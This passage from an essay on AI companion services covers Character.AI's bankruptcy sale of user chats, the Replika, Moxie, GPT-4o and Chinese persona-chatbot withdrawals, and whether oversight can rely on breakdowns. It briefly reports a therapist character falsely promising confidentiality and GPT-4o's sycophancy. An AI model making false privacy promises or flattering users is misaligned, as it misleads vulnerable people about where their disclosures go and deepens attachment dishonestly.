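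The broad outline of the company's money problems was also public. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* put revenue in mid-2025 at about $30 million a year, most of it from a $9.99 monthly subscription. A flat subscription is an awkward way to fund a companion because every reply uses computing power, so the people most attached to their characters cost the most to serve but pay no more than anyone else.

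The legal risk was the most visible. Families had sued over teenagers' suicides and self-harm, and in 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and its founders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a complaint in that case is the source for the figure of more than 21.6 million US accounts in the company's own records, which became important later.

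By September 2026, a journalist or regulator could have pieced together that Character.AI had lost its founders, relied on other organisations' models and needed money. But someone who opened the app each night to talk to a character had little reason to look into this.

### What the bankruptcy papers added

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the US, which allows a company to keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts or sells its assets. The company estimated its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*, a Reuters report.

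A day later the chief executive, Colin Adams, gave a sworn account of the business. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue in August 2026 was $5.3 million, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. Monthly revenue had more than doubled since mid-2025, yet the company was losing about $8–9 million a month. Computing made up 45% of its costs.

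These figures allow a rough estimate of what a companion costs to run. If the loss and the computing share both held for August, total costs were $13–14 million and computing alone cost about $6 million, more than the month's revenue. Adams counted about 12 million monthly users, so the average user brought in about 44 cents that month and cost about 50 cents in computing, plus a share of staff and legal costs.

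Adams had an interest in convincing the court that a quick sale was necessary, but he gave the figures under oath. In its court papers, the company also blamed its legal costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company admitted the business would have been unsustainable even without those costs. Koebler adds that the company had tried to cut expenses by making the product worse, which didn't work. If so, some users will have had worse conversations because the company was short of money, without being able to tell that this was the reason.

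The number of users is uncertain. State attorneys general cited more than 20 million a month, while another filing put current and past users at about 163 million. Rijo notes that Adams's declaration leaves unclear whether the company counted its 12 million users before or after it removed open-ended chat for minors. It is also unclear whether the company's estimate that active users spend an average of 120 minutes a day on the service dates from before or after that change.

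The papers also showed that the company already had close ties to Disney. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims. It had hired Character.AI's previous chief executive before the bankruptcy filing. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (Character.AI Team, 2026) also lists a Transition Services Agreement between the two companies dated 18 September, more than three weeks before the filing. Under such an agreement, one company normally keeps supplying work or systems to another during a handover. Adams came from Areté Partners, the firm Character.AI proposed as its financial adviser.

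Someone who renewed a subscription in late September would have seen the usual app and characters, and probably had no way of knowing that any of this was happening. Staffing had changed a great deal, but that need not have affected the conversation.

Disney's licence didn't include the Character.AI app. In *An Update on Character.ai*, the Character.AI Team (2026) told users on 12 October that the platform was still running and subscriptions would continue, but that the company would wind it down if nobody made a suitable bid to keep it open. Under the original timetable, a sale had to close by 17 December, so millions of people's companions depended on the company finding a buyer within about two months.

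### Chat histories as an asset

Character.AI keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. This archive lets users pick up a conversation with a character where they left off. In a bankruptcy, the company can also sell the archive to help pay its creditors.

The chat archive that Character.AI planned to auction covers more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million that belong to minors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the original sale plan also included IP addresses, location-related data and the risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged. Some users had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The company stopped minors from chatting freely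 in 2025, but it still held what they had written.

When two consumer groups tested a therapist character, it responded, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (quoted in Jones, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, 2026). The model generated this because it suited the role. The company's commitments were in its privacy policy, which the persona could not change.

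The parties disagreed about what the policy allowed. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, quotes a line the states relied on: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Character.AI argued that the policy already permitted a transfer, as the anoni.net community reports in *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases, called the policy "ambiguous". It also wanted the company to put earlier versions of the policy on record and show how it had told users about changes, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026). The earlier versions matter because people who joined in different years may have agreed to different terms.

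In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired Character.ai and its users' data. Rijo reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) that the company's template sale contract, filed on 5 November, contained none of them. The template also said that investigations by attorneys general would not count as a material adverse effect, the legal threshold for a serious problem with the business.

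The states and the US Trustee had more success with their request for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises a bankruptcy court on the sale of personal data. On 30 October Judge Brendan Shannon only encouraged the company to consider one, but by 18 November the court had ordered the appointment and the Trustee had chosen Lucy Thomson, a data privacy specialist. Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*, describes a broad remit that covers any proposed sale of accounts, chat data, sensitive personal information or AI-related assets. Thomson can only advise the judge, and she started less than two weeks before the auction.

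### A buyer with a hidden backer

On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the lead bidder for the app and almost everything else that Disney wasn't licensing. A lead bidder, or "stalking horse", makes an opening offer that others have to beat. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Its founders had registered the company in Delaware the day before it was chosen.

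Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial sponsor confidential, arguing that disclosure could reveal the sponsor's investment strategy. Harrison Dupré reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) that the judge approved the lead bidder on 24 November on condition that the company name the sponsor. The sponsor was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Until then, the public knew the name of the shell company bidding for users' conversations but not who was financing the bid.

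The two sides had signed a contract on 16 November. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes its main terms for users. Character.AI made promises to the buyer about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators, but those promises expired when the sale closed. The buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules after that. The deal depended on a court order that would let the chats move without further consent, protect the buyer from liability for past conversations, and impose no duties on the buyer that it hadn't accepted.

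In October the company had told users that its privacy practices were unchanged. That may have been true, but it described the practices of a company that was trying to sell the platform.

On 20 November the states, whose coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to the sale. They argued that state law barred the company from selling users' personal information, especially chats that users wrote as minors or that contained sensitive details. They also argued that anyone taking over the platform would need to have the safeguards that state laws on companion chatbots require. At a minimum, they wanted the court to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information from any sale.

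### Removing the chats but keeping the model

The states asked the court to exclude models trained on the sensitive data as well. Character.AI says it trains its models on people's conversations. As Jones points out, deleting a conversation doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it, and personal information can sometimes be recovered from a trained model. Outsiders don't know, for example, whether the training data includes the chats of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user who died by suicide in 2024.

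The states cited earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had ordered companies to destroy models. In 2022 it required WW International and Kurbo to destroy specified children's data and any algorithms they had built with personal information from children under 13 in the Kurbo programme. It issued a similar order to Everalbum, whose photo app had collected biometric data.

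If a court followed these examples, the model behind a character could disappear because of how the company collected data years earlier. An adult user with no connection to that data could lose the companion's familiar voice. The service therefore depends on the legal status of old training data, which even an engineer examining the running service could miss. Character.AI told the proposed buyer that it had kept records, "in material respects", of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale of the data and models until somebody has reviewed how the company built them.

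### The auction result and the delayed hearing

The auction took place on 1 December, and the company announced the result the next day. Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including the brand, website, apps and AI models, with a bid worth more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney won its licence for $20 million. Immersive Holdings would get the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs fell through.

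In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the Character.AI Team (2026) said that Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running and that this was not a sale to a data buyer. User information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Accounts of users under 18 and their associated data would not go to the buyer.

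The company's argument about continuity is reasonable. Someone who has spent two years talking to a character would probably want the new owner to have the chat history, because without it the character could not draw on their past conversations. Privacy regulators worry about this transfer. Banning it outright would protect everyone's privacy but also erase every companion's memory, including for users who would gladly consent. Asking each user to choose would avoid this, but the November contract depended on moving the data without further consent.

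Leaving out minors' accounts is a real concession, but it may cover less than the states wanted. They objected to the sale of any chats that people wrote as minors. Someone who joined at 15 and is now 19 has an adult account that includes chats they wrote as a minor, and a 14-year-old who gave a false age may also have an adult account. The company's announcement doesn't make clear what happens to the chats in either case.

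The company also said in a press release that Smirks and Pangs was committed to keeping its safety and privacy standards, but such a statement protects users much less than a duty in a court order. The court had planned to hold the sale hearing on 3 and 4 December, but the company now says it will be on 7 and 8 December. As of 5 December, then, the court has not approved either sale, and any conditions it may attach are unknown. The company expects to close both sales around 31 December.

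## What have altered and withdrawn companions brought to light?

Character.AI's users can learn from court papers who controls their companions. Earlier cases usually involved no court, so people had to work out what had happened from a notice in the app or from the companion's behaviour. This section compares four cases: the companion app Replika in 2023, the children's robot Moxie in 2024, OpenAI's model GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026, and several Chinese services in July 2026. The changes were made at different layers, so users learned different things from them.

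### Replika loses a feature

Replika, an app from the company Luka, gives each user an AI friend. It reportedly began in 2017 as a digital monument to a dead friend of Luka's co-founder (Vidler and Middleweek, 2026, *Companion AI and Ethical Design*). By early 2023, roughly half of its users had a romantic relationship with their companion, and subscribers could engage in erotic role-play with it. That February, Italy's data protection authority took action against Luka. The company responded by tightening its age checks and removing erotic role-play for users everywhere (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*). It gave users no notice, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on people's relationships with AI.

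The pressure came through the legal layer, but users experienced it in conversation, when their companions began turning them away. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) recall in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that users called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". Like Nadia in the earlier example, they couldn't tell from the replies which layer had changed.

De Freitas and colleagues use the term identity discontinuity for the judgement that a companion is no longer the same individual, even though its name and the account haven't changed. They expected the loss of intimate behaviour to have this effect because people judge identity largely by traits that matter to relationships. The update reached everyone at once, so researchers could treat it as a natural experiment and compare what users wrote before and after a change they hadn't chosen. *Alignment Is Not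 Enough* cites a Harvard Business School working paper in which posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts on Replika's Reddit forum. The rise was so sudden that the update probably caused it. But the figure is a share of posts, not people, and even after the update more than 99% of posts were about something else.

Users had been revealing their attachment for years, often when the app malfunctioned. Vidler and Middleweek collected 14,081 records from about 158,000 posts and comments written on the same forum between March 2017 and 1 January 2021. The companion's replies in those years came from much simpler software than today's language models. They sorted the records with a list of 321 terms and found intimate language in 7,032 (49.9%). "I love" appeared 1,597 times and "scripted", a common complaint, 1,378 times. Vidler and Middleweek argue that errors make visible how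 much people have invested in a companion, which would stay hidden if it never failed. Star and Ruhleder made much the same claim about infrastructure in general.

The 49.9% figure should be treated with some caution. The study presents the records as error reports, but "bug", "error" and "broken" together account for only about 1,650 mentions, and intimate language was one of the five categories the researchers searched for. Some records may therefore have been included because they were affectionate, without mentioning any fault. The average tone was also slightly positive in every category, including functional errors, which fits poorly with the study's conclusion that bugs hurt users emotionally. The study is better evidence that people became attached to Replika early than that its failures hurt them.

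Some of that attachment was a sense of duty. *Alignment Is Not Enough* summarises work by Linnea Laestadius and colleagues, who analysed 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 and found that some users felt Replika had needs of its own that they had to attend to. For someone who felt this way, the 2023 update would have been something Luka did to the companion as well as to its user.

Users learned in 2023 that Luka could withdraw part of a relationship overnight, and that a regulator in one country could trigger this for users everywhere. They could not tell how much of the change the Italian authority had demanded and how much Luka had chosen.

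### Moxie stops talking

Moxie was a small talking robot for children, sold by the American company Embodied. In December 2024 the company told families that it was closing because it had run out of money. The robot needed Embodied's servers to hold a conversation, so it would stop working when they shut down, even though nothing was wrong with the robot itself.

Parents who bought Moxie learned that the robot's ability to talk depended on its maker staying in business. They could not have known this from Moxie's behaviour, because a robot talks the same way whether its maker has enough cash for six weeks or ten years. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that withdrawal causes substantial distress when a company has encouraged attachment without preparing people for an end. They draw on research on Moxie by Waki Kamino and colleagues, titled "Kept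 alive, bricked, revived". After the business failed, reviving the robots depended on work by a community of owners.

### GPT-4o goes, returns and goes again

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people's companions ran on that model. After protests, OpenAI brought it back for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026.

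This case separates the effect of the model from that of the other layers. People kept their accounts, saved memories and the instructions they had written, yet many no longer recognised the companion. They learned that a companion's character depended on a particular model as well as on their shared history. Moving to another company's service did not solve the problem, because they could take their notes and instructions with them but not GPT-4o.

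Users could also infer from the restoration that OpenAI still had the model and could run it, so removing it in August had been a decision rather than a technical necessity. Protest could change that decision, at least for a while. Users campaigned to save the model under the hashtag #Keep4o, and Yuan and colleagues cite the campaign as a case of relational grievances growing into coordinated resistance. Huiqian Lai's 2026 study of the campaign takes its title from the plea "Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human".

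The interviews by Lee and colleagues give some idea of what was at stake for individuals. About half of the 13 people they spoke to described past trauma, such as bereavement, when explaining why the relationship worked for them. Eight volunteered that they were neurodivergent. Five had human partners, four of whom knew about the companion. The researchers found they had to raise some topics, including model changes, with particular care.

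This distress shows how much people valued the old model, but we would need other evidence to know how it affected them. Lee and colleagues note that GPT-4o was unusually prone to sycophancy (agreeing with users and flattering them too readily), which may have deepened their attachment. Some of the warmth people missed may have been flattery. OpenAI had already withdrawn one especially flattering version in April 2025.

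After the protest, outsiders still could not check how much it cost OpenAI to keep GPT-4o running, or how many people relied on it for company rather than for work.

### Chinese assistants drop their characters

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, three months after five state agencies issued them. Around that date, Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba each withdrew a feature that let people create characters and chat with them inside a general assistant. The Chinese notices call these characters agents, but China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) explains that they were persona chatbots for role-play, language practice and writing, unrelated to the newer agents that shop or book travel.

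Users had made many of the characters on Doubao, ByteDance's assistant. It had more than 8 million in May 2024, when 26 million people used it each month, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). By June 2026 it had 382 million monthly users, but nobody has published a newer count of characters.

The companies ended the feature on different terms, while some dedicated companion apps stayed open. Yuan and colleagues compiled these details from platform notices and press reports:

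| Service | What the company did | Terms for users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Retired the feature on 30 June | The app stopped showing conversations at closure, so users had to copy them beforehand |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Retired the feature on 15 July | Users could view and save characters and conversations until 15 October |
| Qianwen (Alibaba) | Retired the feature by 15 July | Users could export conversations beforehand but lost access at closure |
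| Maoxiang (ByteDance) | Stayed open | Limits on minors, and reminders after two hours of use |
| Xingye | Stayed open | Minors needed a guardian's details, saw fewer characters and had no access from 22:00 to 06:00 |

Doubao gave users twelve days' notice, on 3 July, that its AI agents would go offline. *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company attributed the change to an adjustment to product functions. The company suggested that users save important material as screenshots or exported text, and pointed them to Maoxiang, where they could create new characters.

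ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a 24-year-old woman who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and never got to say goodbye. She compared the separation to parents forcing a couple apart. Another user, surnamed Chen, told Sixth Tone that she had based a character on her ex-boyfriend, with recordings of his voice, and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. She moved her data to Maoxiang and then paid for another version on a third platform, but neither felt the same. Her case also shows why a regulator might worry, because the chatting had become an addiction and made her cling harder to the past when she had hoped it would help her move on. She grieved when it ended and said she would gladly pay to have it back.

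### How Yuan and colleagues studied the reaction

The fullest evidence comes from RedNote, a Chinese social network where people often write detailed first-person accounts. Yuan and colleagues searched posts from 10 April to 10 August 2026, pairing each of five terms for the shutdown with each of eleven terms for companionship, particular platforms and users' responses. After removing videos and incomplete records, they had 4,035 posts with images. A language model running on their own computers classified 1,556 of these as relevant. In a test on 200 posts that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, the model matched their labels on 189.

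They then drew 120 posts at random from the weeks before the shutdown, the three days around it and the weeks after, making sure to include short and long posts, and busy and quiet discussions. By the time they collected the discussions, 31 posts were no longer public. The researchers read the remaining 89 posts, with their 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, and coded them by theme. To protect the writers, they published paraphrases rather than quotations.

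A sample like this can show what kinds of experience people had and how they argued about them, but not how common each was. People who post about a loss may be more distressed than those who don't, or better with computers, and some commenters may never have had a companion. Coverage of the later weeks is also thin, because 14 of the 34 posts from after the shutdown had disappeared. The study ended two months before Doubao's October deadline, so it doesn't cover how people felt once they could no longer open their old conversations.

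### Why saved conversations often did not bring the companion back

To keep a companion, some users left the old account untouched in case the company reversed its decision. Others moved the character's description and chat history to another app, or rebuilt the character themselves with a model they rented or ran at home. Many did more than one. Moving a companion took work. Users reformatted histories, rewrote instructions, had the old companion summarise its own personality, and then tested what the new one could recall.

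Companions moved to another service often kept their names but seemed like strangers. In one of the RedNote discussions that Yuan and colleagues analysed, a user wrote that the transferred companion seemed unaware of their past and mentioned events that had never happened. Another said that the loving words were still there but the warmth had gone. A third compared the move to losing a lover for a second time. Some services stored the imported history but didn't use it when it mattered, and some couldn't send messages unprompted, which for some users had been a large part of the companion's presence.

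*当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, explains that a chat log records what a character said but can't preserve how the character would reply next, because that depends on layers of the service the user doesn't own. It is a bit like having every letter a friend ever wrote to you. You could learn the friend's style and history from them, but you couldn't get an answer to a new letter.

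Some transfers did work. One person moved a companion to another platform and found that they could talk naturally, with the details of earlier conversations intact. Another rebuilt the character, the model and the shared memories in a new setting and felt that the companion had come back. Yuan and colleagues could not identify any fixed set of features that determined whether a transfer worked, and they did not test the migrated companions themselves. A full archive was not enough for many people, but having one meant they could still try to rebuild the companion later. One user who was advised to rebuild a companion at home replied that they had no computer, and someone else told them to save the records anyway and rebuild later.

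Rebuilding a companion also replaced one kind of dependence with another. One commenter warned that the supplier of a rented model can withdraw it, and running a model at home takes equipment and skill that most people don't have. People who moved to another app had to trust a second company not to do what the first had done.

### Working out what the law required

Users also wanted to know whom to blame, and the companies' notices gave them little help. Doubao's notice mentioned only a product adjustment. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), a state newspaper report, said in its headline that the closures were meant to comply with regulation, but an industry observer it quoted thought the companies might also be cutting investment in a business with limited commercial prospects. ABC News reports a widespread suspicion that the government wanted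 women to spend less time with virtual partners and have more children, but offers no evidence that this was a motive.

Users reasoned that all the services faced the same rules, so if the rules had required companies to remove companions, every service should have removed them. Maoxiang and Xingye had not. One RedNote user therefore argued that ByteDance had closed Doubao's characters to push people towards Maoxiang, and called for a boycott. A commenter objected that the rules might apply differently to Maoxiang because it had different safeguards and was built for role-play. Others replied that Doubao had restrictions too, and that its adult users could have stayed.

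The comparison between Doubao and Maoxiang is the most informative because ByteDance runs both. It shows that the rules did not force the company to give up companion characters altogether, and the rules ban virtual partners outright only for minors. But a rule can make a feature expensive without forbidding it. Finding the minors among Doubao's 382 million monthly users, most of whom presumably came for other things, may have looked like too much trouble for a side feature. That would be a commercial choice caused by regulation, and both the company and the state would share responsibility for it.

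Companies may also have received instructions that users never saw. Regulators had already briefed the major platforms on the rules, according to 杨 (2026) in *豆包、千问双双砍掉智能体功能，7月15日同步下线*, a report for the Chinese business site DoNews. If officials used those briefings to tell companies what they expected, the published text would not show it. Yuan and colleagues treat users' explanations as interpretations and say that their evidence can't establish why any company acted as it did.

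Users' requests were fairly moderate. Many accepted protections for minors, and some would have put up with identity checks or reasonable charges to keep an existing companion. They wanted longer notice, complete exports, read-only access to old conversations and a way to appeal. Some found that even the ordinary channels had gone, including one who tried to get a refund but could no longer reach the company.

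Users got more help from each other than from the companies. They shared export tools and tutorials, and one described a stranger helping to sort and save a whole conversation history. They also quarrelled, and some called those who moved to Maoxiang traitors. Others urged people to leave bad reviews for Maoxiang to put pressure on ByteDance, and Maoxiang's users replied that they had companions of their own to lose.

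It remains unclear whether ByteDance erased users' conversations or kept them. Sixth Tone and Ma and Zhang both wrote that Doubao would permanently delete the data on 15 October. The notice that IT之家 reported was vaguer. After that date, the company would handle the data under its privacy policy, and users would no longer be able to view or recover it in Doubao. This would be true in either case, and users could not tell from the app which had happened.

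### Designing an ending

*Replika* users still had a companion, but it seemed changed, whereas Yuanbao's characters disappeared. People can react differently to the same event depending on how they explain it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied these explanations in five Reddit forums about chatbots and AI relationships. They used a language model to search 307,717 posts for accounts of a companion changing or ending, then read about 800 posts closely, stopping when two further rounds turned up nothing new. They report that over 80,000 posts discussed endings, but this is probably too high, because only one in ten of the 500 posts they labelled by hand did, which would suggest a total of about 31,000.

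Many of the writers thought of the companion as separate from the company's system. One said of a companion who had moved to another app, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." When a filter interrupted a conversation, such users felt that the stock chatbot had intruded, and when a model changed, they blamed the company for hurting a companion they believed was still in there. This fits the earlier point that people attend to the persona and overlook what produces it. Believing that the companion is intact but trapped also gives them a reason to keep trying prompts that might free it.

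Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who believed a change was reversible often got stuck in cycles of attempted repair. One kept feeding old letters and conversations back into the chatbot and couldn't stop, despite knowing that it would "glitch, and die again". People who thought the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. The researchers also report more closure among those who ended it themselves. However, their summary table lists repeated fixing as a frequent response to nearly every kind of loss, including final ones and ones the user had chosen, so the contrast is less sharp than it first appears. Forum posts also can't show that believing in finality helps people recover, because those who were coping better may have found it easier to accept that the companion was gone.

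If the finding holds, OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o was about as hard on attached users as it could have been. When the company brought the model back, users learned that a loss might be temporary, but the model was withdrawn for good six months later. Not restoring it in August 2025 would have been clearer, but users would have had no time to prepare. A company can provide both clarity and time to prepare only by announcing the ending properly the first time.

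Among other potentially harmful traits, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the lack of a natural endpoint to relationships with companions and their vulnerability to "sunsetting", when a company discontinues a product. A human friendship may fade as people move house or marry, but a companion is available every night for as long as the service runs, so somebody other than the user is likely to decide when the relationship ends.

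Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose designing a companion's ending from the start, guided by four principles: closure instead of ambiguous loss, recovery instead of rumination, practice instead of artificial intimacy, and connection with other people instead of dependency. One of their mock-ups is a cloud-shaped companion with few human features and a life cycle that the user knows about from the first day. In another, the companion helps the user practise social skills that will last after it is gone. They say that no major platform had deliberately designed an ending, and nobody has yet tested whether these designs reduce distress.

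The people on RedNote might well reject some of the design principles, which aim to help people let go. They mostly wanted the companion back, or failing that a good copy of the records. Yuan and colleagues would leave more of the choice to users, with notice, usable exports and an optional farewell. They would also have any evaluation include both people who prefer to leave and people who want to rebuild. This seems the safer starting point while the evidence is thin, because users can choose between keeping their records and saying goodbye only if they still have the records.

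### Who had control all along

These companies had the power to change or withdraw their companions long before they used it. Luka could have removed erotic role-play in any month that users were paying for it, and OpenAI could have retired GPT-4o a year earlier. Users discovered who controlled the relationship only when it changed, because until then the company's control had made no difference to the conversation. Even then, they discovered only part of what the company could do and why. Doubao's users now know that ByteDance could end a two-year relationship on twelve days' notice, but they still don't know whether it had to, or whether it has kept what they wrote.

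## Can oversight rely on breakdowns to reveal problems?

If people learn who controls a companion only when it changes or disappears, a regulator might decide to wait for failures and study them closely. This would be cheap, and companies would not have to open their records until something went wrong.

*Maintenance and Its Knowledges* (Denis, Florentin and Pontille, 2023) traces the idea that people learn from breakdowns to the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who in 1927 contrasted using a tool without thinking about it with the moment when it malfunctions and becomes a puzzle. From the late 1980s, sociologists of technology turned this idea into a research method, studying accidents because they expose systems that people normally have no reason to question. Steven Jackson, who studies repair, writes that breakdown has "world-disclosing properties" (quoted in Places Journal's *Maintenance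 and Care*). *Internet down* (Plantin, 2021) suggests using outages to learn how our infrastructures work and for whom.

As a case for waiting, the argument would go roughly like this:

1. While a system works, the people who depend on it don't notice it.
2. When it breaks down, they do.
3. What they notice shows them how the system works and what is wrong with it.
4. Every serious problem sooner or later causes a breakdown.
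5. The lesson comes early enough, and at a low enough cost, to be worth waiting for.

Therefore, overseers can rely on breakdowns. Plantin's suggestion depends only on something like the first three premises. A regulator who plans to wait for breakdowns also has to assume the last two, which go well beyond Star's original claim that infrastructure becomes visible when it fails.

### Infrastructure that people are meant to notice

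*The Politics and Poetics of Infrastructure* (Larkin, 2013) disputes the premise that infrastructure is invisible until it breaks. Larkin, an anthropologist, considers this partly true but "flatly untenable" as a description of infrastructure in general. The review lists one of Larkin's own earlier books among the works that repeat the claim.

Larkin argues that infrastructure does a technical job but also makes an impression on people, and that the impression sometimes matters more. Larkin compares this to poetry, where a writer may choose a word more for its rhyme than its meaning. Socialist Albania, for example, built miles of empty roads while largely preventing people from owning cars. Indonesia's President Suharto launched the Palapa satellite by pressing a button set among the jewels of a ceremonial dagger, a traditional symbol of Javanese kingship. In one Mumbai slum, residents knew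 their two water pipes by their diameters and by the politicians who had supplied them. The politicians expected votes in return, so the arrangement worked only if people noticed the pipes.

Other people pay attention to infrastructure for practical reasons. Residents of Soweto could take apart, reassemble and hack their water meters, and rural Zanzibaris knew how much electricity each of their appliances used. Larkin concludes that infrastructure ranges from invisible to grand spectacle, and that researchers should ask how and why people make a system more or less visible.

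Star's account can explain some of this, because it already ties invisibility to particular groups. A defender could add that Mumbai's water is scarce and comes only periodically, so residents live with a permanent partial breakdown. But that doesn't explain the satellite, which Suharto wanted everyone to admire while it worked, so the first premise is false as a generalisation.

Companion companies also choose what to display. They advertise their characters and announce new models, but keep the standing instructions and the contract with the cloud supplier out of sight. An overseer would do better to ask what the operator shows people and what it leaves out than to assume that the whole service is out of view.

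People can also notice a system because it works too well. *Humanistic infrastructure studies* (2021) uses the term "hyper-functionality" for infrastructure that becomes visible through its effects on users, without necessarily malfunctioning. For example, if a companion mentioned a dead parent's birthday during a cheerful chat, the user would suddenly be aware of its memory store, even though the software had retrieved an accurate note.

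### What people learn from a failure

Young (2021), in *Now You See It (Now You Don't)*, argues that failure teaches people less than scholars of infrastructure tend to assume. Young contrasts the view that a technology works because of how somebody designed and built it with the view that working is an ongoing process, which people must sustain through constant maintenance and repair. Young thinks that experiencing a breakdown does little to move anyone from the first view to the second.

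When a lift stops between floors, the residents see that it is broken and want somebody to fix it. They can't tell from the stopped lift that a technician used to adjust its brakes every month, or that the landlord cancelled those visits in the spring. Once it is running again, they may go on believing that a lift needs no attention until it breaks.

Young therefore recommends studying everyday maintenance, repair and modification. Nagenborg, Stone and colleagues explain in *Technology and the City* that Young accepts the value of breakdowns but worries that focusing only on them distracts us from the work that keeps infrastructure running.

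The people who do this work see the same objects quite differently. Discard Studies' *Beyond breakdown* (2017) describes Paris subway workers who check every day for signs that are mouldy, rusty, discoloured or missing, so that they can act before passengers notice a gap. Passengers find the signs reliable, while the workers see how fragile they are. *Negotiating Visions of Waste* (Alleblas and Hofbauer, 2024) draws on Nagle's study of New York's sanitation workers, where rubbish collection depended on weather forecasts, truck maintenance schedules and a fair amount of luck. Collection always seemed about to stop, even though it looked smooth from outside.

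Denis and colleagues argue that regular contact of this kind produces its own knowledge. In one experiment, people who used algae to clean wastewater judged the system partly by its colour, since healthy algae were green and stressed algae were orange. Ferrigato and Balbi distinguish maintenance, which is constant and hard to see, from repair, which is a visible response to failure. If maintenance succeeds, outsiders have no failure to study.

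A companion service has maintainers too, such as the engineers who install new models and the moderators who read flagged conversations. An engineer with the change records could probably have told Nadia within minutes why Theo's replies had turned cold. The most useful lesson of Young's argument for oversight is that a regulator who interviewed the engineers and read those records would learn things that no user could work out from the replies.

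Relying on these maintainers has a limit, because they work for the operator and mostly look for what it asks them to look for. Their instruments may also miss what users feel. Denis and colleagues describe tensions at a university between the heating system's measurements and people's sense of being hot or cold. An operator's dashboard could similarly show quick replies and few errors on a day when thousands of people found their companions hollow, so overseers would still need to hear from users.

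Breakdowns also have political value, even when people learn little from them. Alleblas and Hofbauer cite Young in saying that people may gain no insight into a system when it reappears, but they also observe that waste becomes a public concern when its collection fails. Similarly, the users who campaigned for GPT-4o knew little about why OpenAI had removed the model, but still got it back for six months. After a breakdown, people seem to realize that they care about a system more readily than they learn what is wrong with it.

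The distress that follows a sudden loss is also easy to misread because, as with GPT-4o, it doesn't show whether the attachment harmed people. Someone who loses a wheelchair and someone who loses a supply of sleeping pills may be equally desperate, and we couldn't tell from their desperation which of the two had been doing them good. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook, those people felt slightly better without it. People who lose a companion might end up better or worse off. To find out, a researcher would need to know how their lives were going before the loss, which is hard to reconstruct from posts written in the week after it.

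### Changes and failures that nobody notices

Suppose a companion challenges 40 of every 100 rash plans users bring to it, and each monthly update lowers that number by one. A user who mentions ten such plans a month would be challenged on four of them, on average, in the first month and 3.9 in the second. After 20 months the companion would challenge users half as often as it did at the start, though nothing would have broken at any point. Long-standing users would have had time to get used to the change, and newer ones would never have known the earlier version.

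A sudden failure can also escape attention if it affects only a small share of users. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a guide for engineers who run online services, gives an example in which a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds but 5% of requests take 20 times as long. Engineers who watched only the average would miss significant changes in the slowest requests. Similarly, a companion service might have a faulty filter that blocks messages about grief for 1% of users. At Character.AI, which has about 12 million monthly users, that would be 120,000 people, each of whom might reasonably assume that no one else had the problem.

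### When the harmful companion is working

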